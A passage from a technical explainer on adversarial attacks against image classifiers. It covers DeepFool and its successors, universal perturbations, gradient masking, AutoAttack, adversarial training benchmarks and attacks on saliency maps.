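With several classes, there is a boundary between the current class $c$ and every other class $k$, where $S_k(x) = S_c(x)$. In a linear classifier these boundaries are flat, and together they enclose the region of class $c$ like the faces of a polyhedron. The shortest way out is through the nearest face. For a network the faces are curved, and DeepFool approximates them afresh at every step:

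1. For each other class $k$, compute the score gap $g_k = S_c(x) - S_k(x)$ and the gradient difference $w_k = \nabla S_k(x) - \nabla S_c(x)$.
2. Estimate the distance to that class as $g_k / \|w_k\|_2$.
3. Pick the class $l$ with the smallest distance and add the step $r_i = \dfrac{g_l}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\, w_l$.
4. Repeat from the new point until the predicted class changes, then add up the steps and multiply by 1.02.

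The class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest. Suppose its score is 1 below the top score and its gradient difference has norm 1, so its distance is 1. If another class scores 2 below the top but has a gradient difference of norm 4, its distance is 0.5. DeepFool moves towards this closer class, while an attack that always aimed at the second-highest-scoring class would need a perturbation twice as long.

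Step 1 needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The CleverHans version lets the user limit how many classes it considers.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the distance to class $k$ becomes $g_k / \|w_k\|_1$ and the step becomes

$$r_i = \frac{g_l}{\|w_l\|_1}\, \text{sign}(w_l)$$

In the example with $f = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, both coordinates now fall by 20/7, or about 2.86. The largest single change drops from 3.2 to 2.86, while the straight-line length rises slightly, from 4 to 4.04. With two classes, the step has the same direction as in FGSM, but DeepFool calculates its size from the score gap instead of leaving it to the user.

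### How small the perturbations were

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured robustness as the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, $\|r\|_2 / \|x\|_2$, averaged over a test set. They compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues. Each cell below gives the average relative perturbation and the time per image:

| Network (data) | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
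|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20, 0.11 s | 1.0, 0.02 s | 0.25, over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11, 0.05 s | 0.39, 0.01 s | 0.12, over 2 s |
| Network in Network, or NIN (CIFAR-10) | 0.023, 1.1 s | 0.12, 0.18 s | 0.024, over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030, 0.22 s | 0.13, 0.05 s | 0.039, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027, 0.51 s | 0.035, 0.05 s | not run |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019, 0.80 s | 0.047, 0.08 s | not run |

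Compared with L-BFGS, the main gain is speed. On the NIN network the two methods found perturbations of almost the same size, but DeepFool took about a fiftieth of the time. This made it practical to measure robustness on ImageNet, where a change of about one five-hundredth of the image's length was enough to fool GoogLeNet. (The paper's text puts the figure at a thousandth, but its own averages are two to three times that.)

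The gap between DeepFool and FGSM looks enormous, up to 25-fold on GoogLeNet, but the comparison favours DeepFool in two ways. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, which is efficient under an ℓ∞ budget and wasteful when we measure straight-line length. For a linear score, a sign-based perturbation that reaches the boundary is longer than the perpendicular by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\, \|w\|_2}{\|w\|_1}$$

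This factor is about 1.25 if the weights follow a bell curve, and about 3.2 if only a tenth of the weights matter and those are equal in size.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also reported ℓ∞ results for the four smaller networks, using DeepFool's ℓ∞ version. Their figures let us compare the two methods in the norm that suits FGSM:

| Network (data) | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | FGSM, ℓ∞ | Ratio in ℓ∞ | Ratio in ℓ2 |
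|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

DeepFool's perturbations are still the smallest on every network, by a factor of two to three instead of four to five. The paper has no ℓ∞ figures for ImageNet, where the ℓ2 gaps were largest.

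DeepFool keeps the other advantage in both tables because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single $\epsilon$ for all images, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them. An easily fooled image therefore received as large a change as a difficult one, while DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each image. *AttackBench* later made the comparison fairer by searching for FGSM's smallest successful $\epsilon$ on each image. It scores attacks from 0 to 100, where 100 means that an attack always matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the benchmark. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool still did modestly better in ℓ∞, scoring 67.0 to FGSM's 56.2.

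### Training on DeepFool's examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the four smaller networks for five more passes through the data, using only perturbed images. With DeepFool's images, robustness rose by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on NIN. With FGSM's images it sometimes fell. The test error on ordinary images also went in opposite directions:

| Network (data) | Extra training on unaltered images | On DeepFool images | On FGSM images |
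|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

They suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large. To check, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by two and three before training, and robustness went down. An enlarged perturbation could turn a handwritten 1 into something that looked like a 7, so the network was learning from wrong labels.

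This explanation is plausible, but it applies more to the chosen $\epsilon$ than to FGSM. On the MNIST LeNet, the FGSM perturbation had, on average, the same norm as the image. Goodfellow and colleagues had used FGSM differently, in a modified training loss, and lowered their MNIST error from 0.94% to 0.84%. The robustness gains were also measured with DeepFool on networks trained on DeepFool's images, so another attack might have shown less improvement.

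In a further experiment, after NIN was trained on FGSM images with a lower learning rate, it appeared far more robust when measured with FGSM than with DeepFool. FGSM also failed to detect a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data.

### One perturbation for many images

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used it to build a single perturbation $v$ that changes the predicted class of most images. The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images one at a time. If $x_i + v$ still has its original class, DeepFool finds the small extra change $\Delta v_i$ that would alter it, and the algorithm updates

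$$v \leftarrow \Pi(v + \Delta v_i)$$

where $\Pi$ brings $v$ back within the budget. It passes through the set repeatedly until $v$ fools a chosen share of the images.

They computed $v$ from 10,000 ImageNet training images, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. They then added $v$ to 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used. This changed the predicted class of 93.7% of the images on VGG-F, 84.0% on ResNet-152 and 77.8% on VGG-19, the lowest rate among the six networks tested. On GoogLeNet, even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the predicted class of over 30% of new images.

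A perturbation computed for one network often fooled others. The one for VGG-19 fooled the other five networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images, but the one for VGG-F fooled VGG-19 on only 42.1%. An attacker with white-box access to one network can therefore compute $v$ once and add it to any image without computing more gradients, and sometimes without access to the target network.

On CaffeNet, a random vector with an ℓ2 length of 2,000, about 4% of a typical image's length, fooled 10% of the images, while a universal perturbation of the same length fooled 85%. This gap suggests that the boundaries near different images have related orientations, because otherwise no single direction could do much better than a random one.

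Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore computed the minimal perturbation for many separate images and compared their directions. Most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. A random vector from the span of the 100 main directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. Shared directions therefore explain part of the effect, and the rest comes from the algorithm selecting a more effective combination of them than a random draw does.

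Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. Five extra training passes reduced the fooling rate on VGG-F from 93.7% to 76.2%, measured with a newly computed perturbation. Repeating the procedure raised the rate to 80.0%.

### Why DeepFool misses the minimum

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. It takes the best step for the current approximation and never revises it. The result can be larger than necessary even with one variable. On $f = x^2 - 1$, start from $x = 0.5$ instead of 2. The slope there is 1 and $f = -0.75$, so the first step goes to 1.25, well past the boundary at 1, and DeepFool stops because the class has changed. After the extra 2%, the perturbation is 0.765, although one just over 0.5 would change the class.

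With more variables, the direction can also be wrong. A minimal ℓ2 perturbation ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool for both properties on CIFAR-10. On a ResNet-18, they could typically shorten its perturbations by about a tenth before the perturbations stopped changing the prediction. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which should be 1. It was 0.89 on the small LeNet and 0.14 on the ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees. Each DeepFool step is perpendicular to a local approximation of the boundary, but the sum of the steps need not be perpendicular to the boundary where the path ends. The analysis of universal perturbations was based on the assumption of a right angle, though its experiment with random vectors does not depend on that.

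DeepFool's distance is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and treating it as exact makes a network seem more robust than it is. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that this is true of every attack of this type. The size of the error varies greatly, however. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five ℓ2 budgets each. Over these 30 cases, the networks' accuracy averaged 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under Croce and Hein's own attack. In the worst case, accuracy under DeepFool was 91.4 percentage points higher than under the best attack.

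DeepFool also cannot target a particular class, because each step moves the image toward whichever class appears nearest. It is useful for estimating how far an image is from being misclassified, but not for making a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### FAB and SuperDeepFool

The attack of Croce and Hein, called FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), keeps DeepFool's linear approximation but remembers where it started. At each step it estimates the nearest boundary and projects both the current point and the original image $x_0$ onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections:

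$$x_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{proj}(x_i) + \alpha\,\text{proj}(x_0)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is at most 0.1 in most of the experiments, so each step is biased slightly toward the original image. The projection also keeps pixel values within their valid range. DeepFool projects without this constraint and then clips the result, which can move the point off the estimated boundary.

When the class changes, FAB moves the point a tenth of the way back towards $x_0$ and continues along the boundary, looking for a closer crossing. At the end, it searches the line between its best example and the original image, and it can restart from random points nearby. When Croce and Hein added these parts to DeepFool separately, each improved the result. On a reduced version of ImageNet, however, PGD did slightly better than FAB in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing defences, includes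 FAB.

SuperDeepFool makes a smaller change. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who first titled their paper "Revisiting DeepFool: generalization and improvement", run ordinary DeepFool until the class changes and then correct the direction:

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(x - x_0)^T \nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\, \nabla f(x)$$

The correction keeps only the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary. If DeepFool has moved the image by (3, 4) and the boundary there is horizontal, the correction discards the sideways 3 and keeps (0, 4), which cuts the length from 5 to 4. If the boundary is curved, the corrected point may fall back into the original class, and DeepFool then runs again from there.

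The gain is large for so little extra work. The table gives the median ℓ2 perturbation and the average number of gradients per image on two ordinary networks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14 gradients) | 0.31 (23) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) |

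DeepFool's perturbations were about three times as long as necessary on both networks. SuperDeepFool's were nearly the same size as FAB's, so its advantage over FAB is mostly that it needs less computation. On an MNIST network with strong defences, an attack called ALMA found smaller perturbations than SuperDeepFool, with a median size of 1.26 compared with 1.37, but it used 1,000 gradients while SuperDeepFool used 52. DeepFool's median was 5.31 with 43 gradients.

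### Where DeepFool stands now

*AttackBench* (AAAI 2025), which maintains a public ranking of attacks, places DeepFool near the bottom. On five CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 2,000 passes per image, DeepFool's best implementation scored 40.6 out of 100 in ℓ2 and 46.8 in ℓ∞, while the leading attacks scored 92.9 and 97.6. Even FGSM, with its budget fitted to each image, scored 62.9 in ℓ∞. The benchmark's published results do not include SuperDeepFool.

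The averages hide large differences between networks. These are the ℓ∞ scores:

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | FGSM, fitted budget | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.0 | 56.2 | 97.7 |
| Certified defence | 79.5 | 84.1 | 96.6 |
| Adversarial training, aimed at unseen attacks | 27.0 | 62.1 | 98.4 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 0.9 | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 59.7 | 60.3 | 98.4 |

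FGSM does better than DeepFool on average mainly because of two defended networks. On the network that obscures its gradients, DeepFool and FAB still changed the class of more than 90% of images, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. Both attacks divide the score gap by the size of the gradient to decide how far to move, so a misleadingly small gradient would make them move much too far. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, which probably explains why it did better there.

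This result also limits Croce and Hein's claim that FAB resists gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Their clearest case was a CIFAR-10 network with extremely large scores, whose accuracy was 90.2% under PGD but only 0.3% under FAB. Scaling a network multiplies its score gaps and its gradients by the same factor, so FAB's steps don't change. That reasoning doesn't apply to a defence that distorts the gradients but not the gaps.

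DeepFool's remaining advantage is that it needs little computation. In ℓ2, the original code used 3 to 7 forward and 19 to 51 backward passes per image, while most of the leading attacks used 500 to 1,000 of each. This makes it useful for a quick estimate, or inside a larger algorithm that needs many small perturbations. For a careful measurement, *AttackBench* suggests combining several attacks, since no single attack was best on every image. Each attack gives an upper bound on the true distance, so the smallest result for each image is the best estimate available.

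Researchers still use DeepFool on its own. *TabAttackBench* (2025) includes it in a comparison of attacks on tabular data. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses it to measure what it calls worst-case robustness in networks with various defences, including JPEG compression and adversarial training. DeepFool's accuracy varies so much between defended networks that a defence can look stronger just because DeepFool performs badly against it.

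## Why are defences tested against attackers who know everything?

Like DeepFool's distances, a network's measured accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the true value. A weaker attack may give a looser bound.

Whether a network has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. If one exists, an attacker who knows little may still find it by sending many queries or by attacking a similar network. Testers therefore use everything that could help the search, including weights and gradients, even if real attackers rarely have them.

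An older argument comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An operator can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing a leaked network means training a new one, which may well share many of the old one's adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assumed an attacker of this kind, who knows the network and the defence but not the random numbers the defence will draw.

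Sometimes a proof supplies a lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. The strongest attack on record leaves it with 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and most networks on the leaderboard have no such proof. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to rule out every method of attack, since a single working one is enough to break the defence.

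### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them, can come from a step as simple as rounding. Suppose a classifier rounds the brightness $x$ of a single pixel to the nearest tenth and computes the score $S = \text{round}(x) - 0.45$. It outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. At $x = 0.47$, the rounded value is 0.5 and the score is 0.05, so the output is "cat". A slightly different $x$ still rounds to 0.5, so the gradient is zero. FGSM does not change the pixel, because the sign of zero is zero, and DeepFool would have to divide by zero. Yet lowering $x$ to 0.44 changes the rounded value to 0.4 and the output to "dog".

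An attacker without access to the gradient could find the adversarial example by trying a few nearby values, so the white-box attack is weaker in this case.

Masking can also result from ordinary arithmetic. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - P_y)\,\nabla_x S_y + \sum_{i \neq y} P_i \,\nabla_x S_i$$

If the computer rounds the correct class's probability $P_y$ to 1 and the others to 0, every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant causes this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein (2020) found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, as they report in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. An attack using the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. The same search with a loss that ignores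 the scale of the scores reduced it to 41.16%.

### Seven of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and reduced the seventh to 55% on MNIST.

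The masking had three causes, and each called for a different remedy. Some defences included a step with no useful derivative, like the rounding above. For these, the attacker runs the network as usual but pretends, when computing the gradient, that the step was something smoother. If $q$ is the rounding step and $f$ the rest of the network, then $q(x) \approx x$, and the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(q(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = q(x)}$$

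In the one-pixel example this gives a slope of 1 instead of 0. The attacker now knows to make the pixel darker, and three steps of 0.01 reach 0.44. Athalye and colleagues called the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the smooth replacement in the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless on the defences where they compared the two.

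Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, for example by resizing it. A single gradient then describes only one random draw. The attacker averages over many:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

Each $t_j$ is one random transformation. This method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), finds a perturbation that works for most of the draws.

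The remaining defences passed the image through a long optimisation loop, which made gradients vanish or explode during backpropagation. Attackers avoided differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged.

Masking is often an accident, so Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms that a defence's designers can check for:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
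- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring success to 100%, although the attacker could then replace the whole image.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of a particular defence. In 2017 almost no defence papers tested against one, but by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and got past all thirteen with well-known techniques. Often the original testers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

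One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off and make the loss jump. The gradient at any point is therefore accurate only very close to that point. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image and followed the average for 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives much higher accuracy under attack, so adding k-winners-take-all had made the network less robust.

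Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise and measuring how much the class scores moved. It caught the standard PGD attack because the network classified its images with abnormally high confidence, and the standard Carlini–Wagner attack because its images lay so close to the decision boundary that noise often changed their class. The adaptive attack took an ordinary image of another class and adjusted the input until its scores matched that image's. When it also averaged over the noise, it fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the examples.

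Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

### AutoAttack

In the same year, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, an automatic test that runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. They presented it as the minimum test that any new defence should face, not as the strongest possible attack.

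| Component | Method | Largest gap to the best component on the same network |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the cross-entropy loss | 89 points |
| APGD-DLR, targeted | PGD on a scale-free loss, for nine target classes | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | smallest change, for nine target classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | random changes to square patches, using only the scores | 70 points |

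The two APGD versions adjust their step size automatically. They start with a step size of twice the budget and check progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far.

The scale-free loss is the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{S_y - \max_{i \neq y} S_i}{S_{(1)} - S_{(3)}}$$

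where $S_{(1)}$ and $S_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is $-4/8 = -0.5$. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves it at −0.5, so the trick of inflating the scores no longer works. (The targeted version changes the formula slightly.)

AutoAttack lowered accuracy below the figure reported in the original paper for 48 of 49 defended networks without random components, and came within 0.03 points of the reported figure for the other. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight of those.

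Tests on a k-winners-take-all network show that combining attacks helps, but that a fixed set can still overestimate robustness. FAB left the network's accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, the two versions of APGD reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. Together, these four attacks, which make up AutoAttack, reduced it to 18.50%. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one more run of APGD. Passing AutoAttack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a serious attempt to break the particular defence.

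### Adversarial training

One of the two defences from 2018 that did not mask gradients was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. (The other was a variant of it.) Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

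The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by altering the images within the allowed limits. For each batch, the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent, then updates the weights on the altered images. With seven attack steps per image, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one. Training against weak attacks teaches the network to resist only weak attacks, so the quality of the search matters in training as well as in testing.

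Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has lost only a few points to later attacks, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% under AutoAttack. Most progress since then has come from larger networks, more training data and refinements of the same idea. These are the leading results on RobustBench in 2026:

| Data | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
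| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

An undefended CIFAR-10 network scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack, so defences greatly improve accuracy under attack. But the best defended network in the first row, which trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, still misclassifies about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right when an attacker changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

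The ℓ2 and ImageNet figures are probably a little high. Both are for MeanSparse, an operator added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its features, and come from Bunzel, who ranks models by AutoAttack alone. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, MeanSparse first appeared to reach 75.28%, which would be the record. According to RobustBench, an attack adapted with BPDA lowered that figure to 73.10%, and lowered the CIFAR-100 figure from 44.78% to 42.25%.

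Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with undefended networks of the same architecture, where published figures existed. The defended models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the benchmark.

### Two defences from 2026

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a label and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Half the time, the training program substitutes a random guess. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.00% for one trained normally. The attack's ℓ2 budget was 7.0, fourteen times the budget RobustBench uses.

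Further tests by Zou and colleagues show that most of this advantage is gradient masking. During the attack, successive gradients of the normally trained network pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. In the new network the cosine was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. Under AutoAttack's first component, the two networks scored 16.71% and 15.42%. Adversarial examples computed on the normally trained network reduced the new one's score to 8.29%, so a black-box attack did far better than a white-box one. Zou and colleagues conclude that the training makes adversarial examples harder to find by following gradients but doesn't remove them.

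They are more hopeful about combining it with adversarial training. The combined network kept 36.27% accuracy under AutoAttack's first component, against 24.87% for adversarial training alone. But it shows the same symptom, since PGD on the network itself left 48.63% accuracy, while adversarial examples made on the network with adversarial training alone left 22.56%. Adversarial training alone is also a weak baseline here, because both networks trained against single-step FGSM with a budget of 3/255, an ℓ2 length of at most 0.65.

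An informed attacker would naturally try borrowing examples from a normally trained network, so the tests were partly adaptive. But Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they designed no attack specifically for networks trained by reinforcement learning. The obvious one to try is averaging gradients over nearby points, which worked against k-winners-take-all, a defence with equally erratic gradients. Until someone tries it, the combined network's lead could reflect real robustness or more gradient masking.

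elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, studied networks that sort internet traffic into harmless and malicious. They tested about 2,200 configurations and recommend a single hidden layer, about 30 input features and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. At a budget of 0.5, fewer than 30% of attacks on this undefended network succeeded. Against deeper ReLU networks with adversarial training and all 123 features, more than half did.

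elShehaby and Matrawy used FGSM and two iterated versions of it, including PGD. They did not adapt any of these attacks to the design, and they ran no transfer or query attack. This matters especially because they attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking, which they count as a strength. They also argue that a design that survives a white-box attacker must do even better against a realistic one. That would follow if they had used the strongest white-box attack, but when gradients are masked, an attacker who ignores them can do better than one who relies on them.

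Some of the benefit may still be real. With 30 features instead of 123, the same ℓ∞ budget allows only about a quarter of the total change, so by the linear argument the score should move less. The attacks also lowered the shallow networks' confidence considerably, so the gradients were of some use. The undefended image classifier that falls to 0% on RobustBench also uses ReLU, so ReLU's zero gradients alone don't stop an attacker. An adaptive test could give ReLU a smooth derivative in the backward pass, or compute the examples on a network with smoother units and the same 30 features. The recommended network trains in about eight seconds, so either test would take little compute.

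## How were saliency maps first attacked?

The loop behind PGD can increase any quantity that has a useful gradient with respect to the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used it to change the saliency map while keeping the prediction the same. Baniecki and Biecek call this the first adversarial attack on explanations. A short version appeared at a workshop in 2017, and the full paper appeared at AAAI in 2019.

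The attacker's problem is

$$\max_\delta \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad C(x+\delta) = C(x)$$

Here $I(x)$ is the map, $C(x)$ is the predicted class as before, and $D$ measures how far the new map is from the old one. To get $I(x)$, Ghorbani and colleagues took the absolute value of each attribution and divided it by the sum of the absolute values over the image. Without the division, an attack could make the whole map fainter without changing the ranking of the pixels.

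### Three ways to disturb a map

Ghorbani and colleagues used three objectives for $D$ that are smoother than a count of the pixels that drop out of the top $k$. A count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

The top-k objective lowers the total importance of $B$, the $k$ highest-ranked pixels in the original map. The centre-of-mass objective moves $M(x)$, the average pixel position weighted by importance, as far as possible from its original position. The chosen-region objective raises the total importance inside a region $A$ that the attacker picks.

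Take a row of four pixels whose importances change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.15, 0.4, 0.25):

| Objective | $D$ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, with $k = 2$ | $-\sum_{i \in B} I(x')_i$ | −0.8 | −0.35 |
| Centre of mass | $\lVert M(x') - M(x) \rVert_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chosen region, the fourth pixel | $\sum_{i \in A} I(x')_i$ | 0.1 | 0.25 |

All three values of $D$ have gone up, and neither of the two original top pixels is still in the top two.

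The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image and compute its map.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the current image, and move every pixel by a step $\alpha$ along the sign of its gradient.
3. Clip the image to the budget, as in PGD.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 300 times in the experiments, with $\alpha = 0.5$ on the 0–255 scale.
5. Among all the images along the way, keep the one with the largest $D$ that the network still puts in the original class.

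The predicted class matters only in step 5. The earlier steps could change it, but the perturbation that alters the map most is usually not the one that alters the prediction.

The amount of computation an attack requires depends on the explanation method. Ghorbani and colleagues computed integrated gradients from 100 points along the path, so a 300-step attack on one image requires computing 30,000 gradients and differentiating through each of them.

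### Why ReLU networks need a stand-in

A saliency map consists of derivatives, so step 2 needs second derivatives of the class score. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, whose slope is 0 for a negative input $z$ and 1 for a positive one. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its input gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border. The second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, and an update based on their sign changes no pixels.

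(Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the distance from the baseline, so its derivative isn't exactly zero. But what remains contains no information about how the gradients themselves will change.)

This resembles gradient masking, although nobody designed it as a defence. The map can still change abruptly when the image crosses a border, but the gradient doesn't point to the border. To get around this, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU with softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, which follows ReLU closely except near zero, where it bends smoothly. At $z = -0.5$, ReLU's slope and second derivative are both 0. Softplus has a slope of 0.38 and a second derivative of 0.24, so the attacker can calculate that raising $z$ will increase this unit's influence. In the real network, the slope jumps from 0 to 1 when $z$ passes zero.

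They used softplus only to compute the perturbation, then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network, where the attack still worked. This is in effect a transfer attack between two versions of one network.

### What happened to the maps

The main experiment used 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small pretrained classifier, had labelled correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three kinds of map (simple gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients) with budgets of up to $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale. As a baseline, they randomly moved every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$.

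They used two measures to compare the maps before and after the attack. Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ most important pixels that are still in the top $k$ afterwards, with $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet. Spearman's rank correlation ranks all the pixels by importance in each map and correlates the two rankings, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks did about equally well on both measures, and both changed the maps far more than random noise did. According to the workshop version, a budget of 2 was enough to change the maps significantly. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, probably because it averages over many points, so a sudden change at one has less effect. CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the larger ImageNet images. In a smaller test on 100 ImageNet images, the attack also worked on Deep Taylor Decomposition,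 a method related to LRP that doesn't use the input gradient directly.

The two attacks differed more in their visible effects. The centre-of-mass attack changed the maps most visibly, and of all the measures Ghorbani and colleagues tried, the distance the centre moved best matched how different the maps looked.

They gave only examples for the chosen-region attack, because the region differs from image to image. In one, the network correctly classified a picture as a trailer truck before and after the attack, but afterward all three kinds of map highlighted a cloud above the truck. The attacker chooses which region the map highlights, but not the map's details. Later attacks could reproduce an entire map chosen by the attacker.

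### Explanations that point to training images

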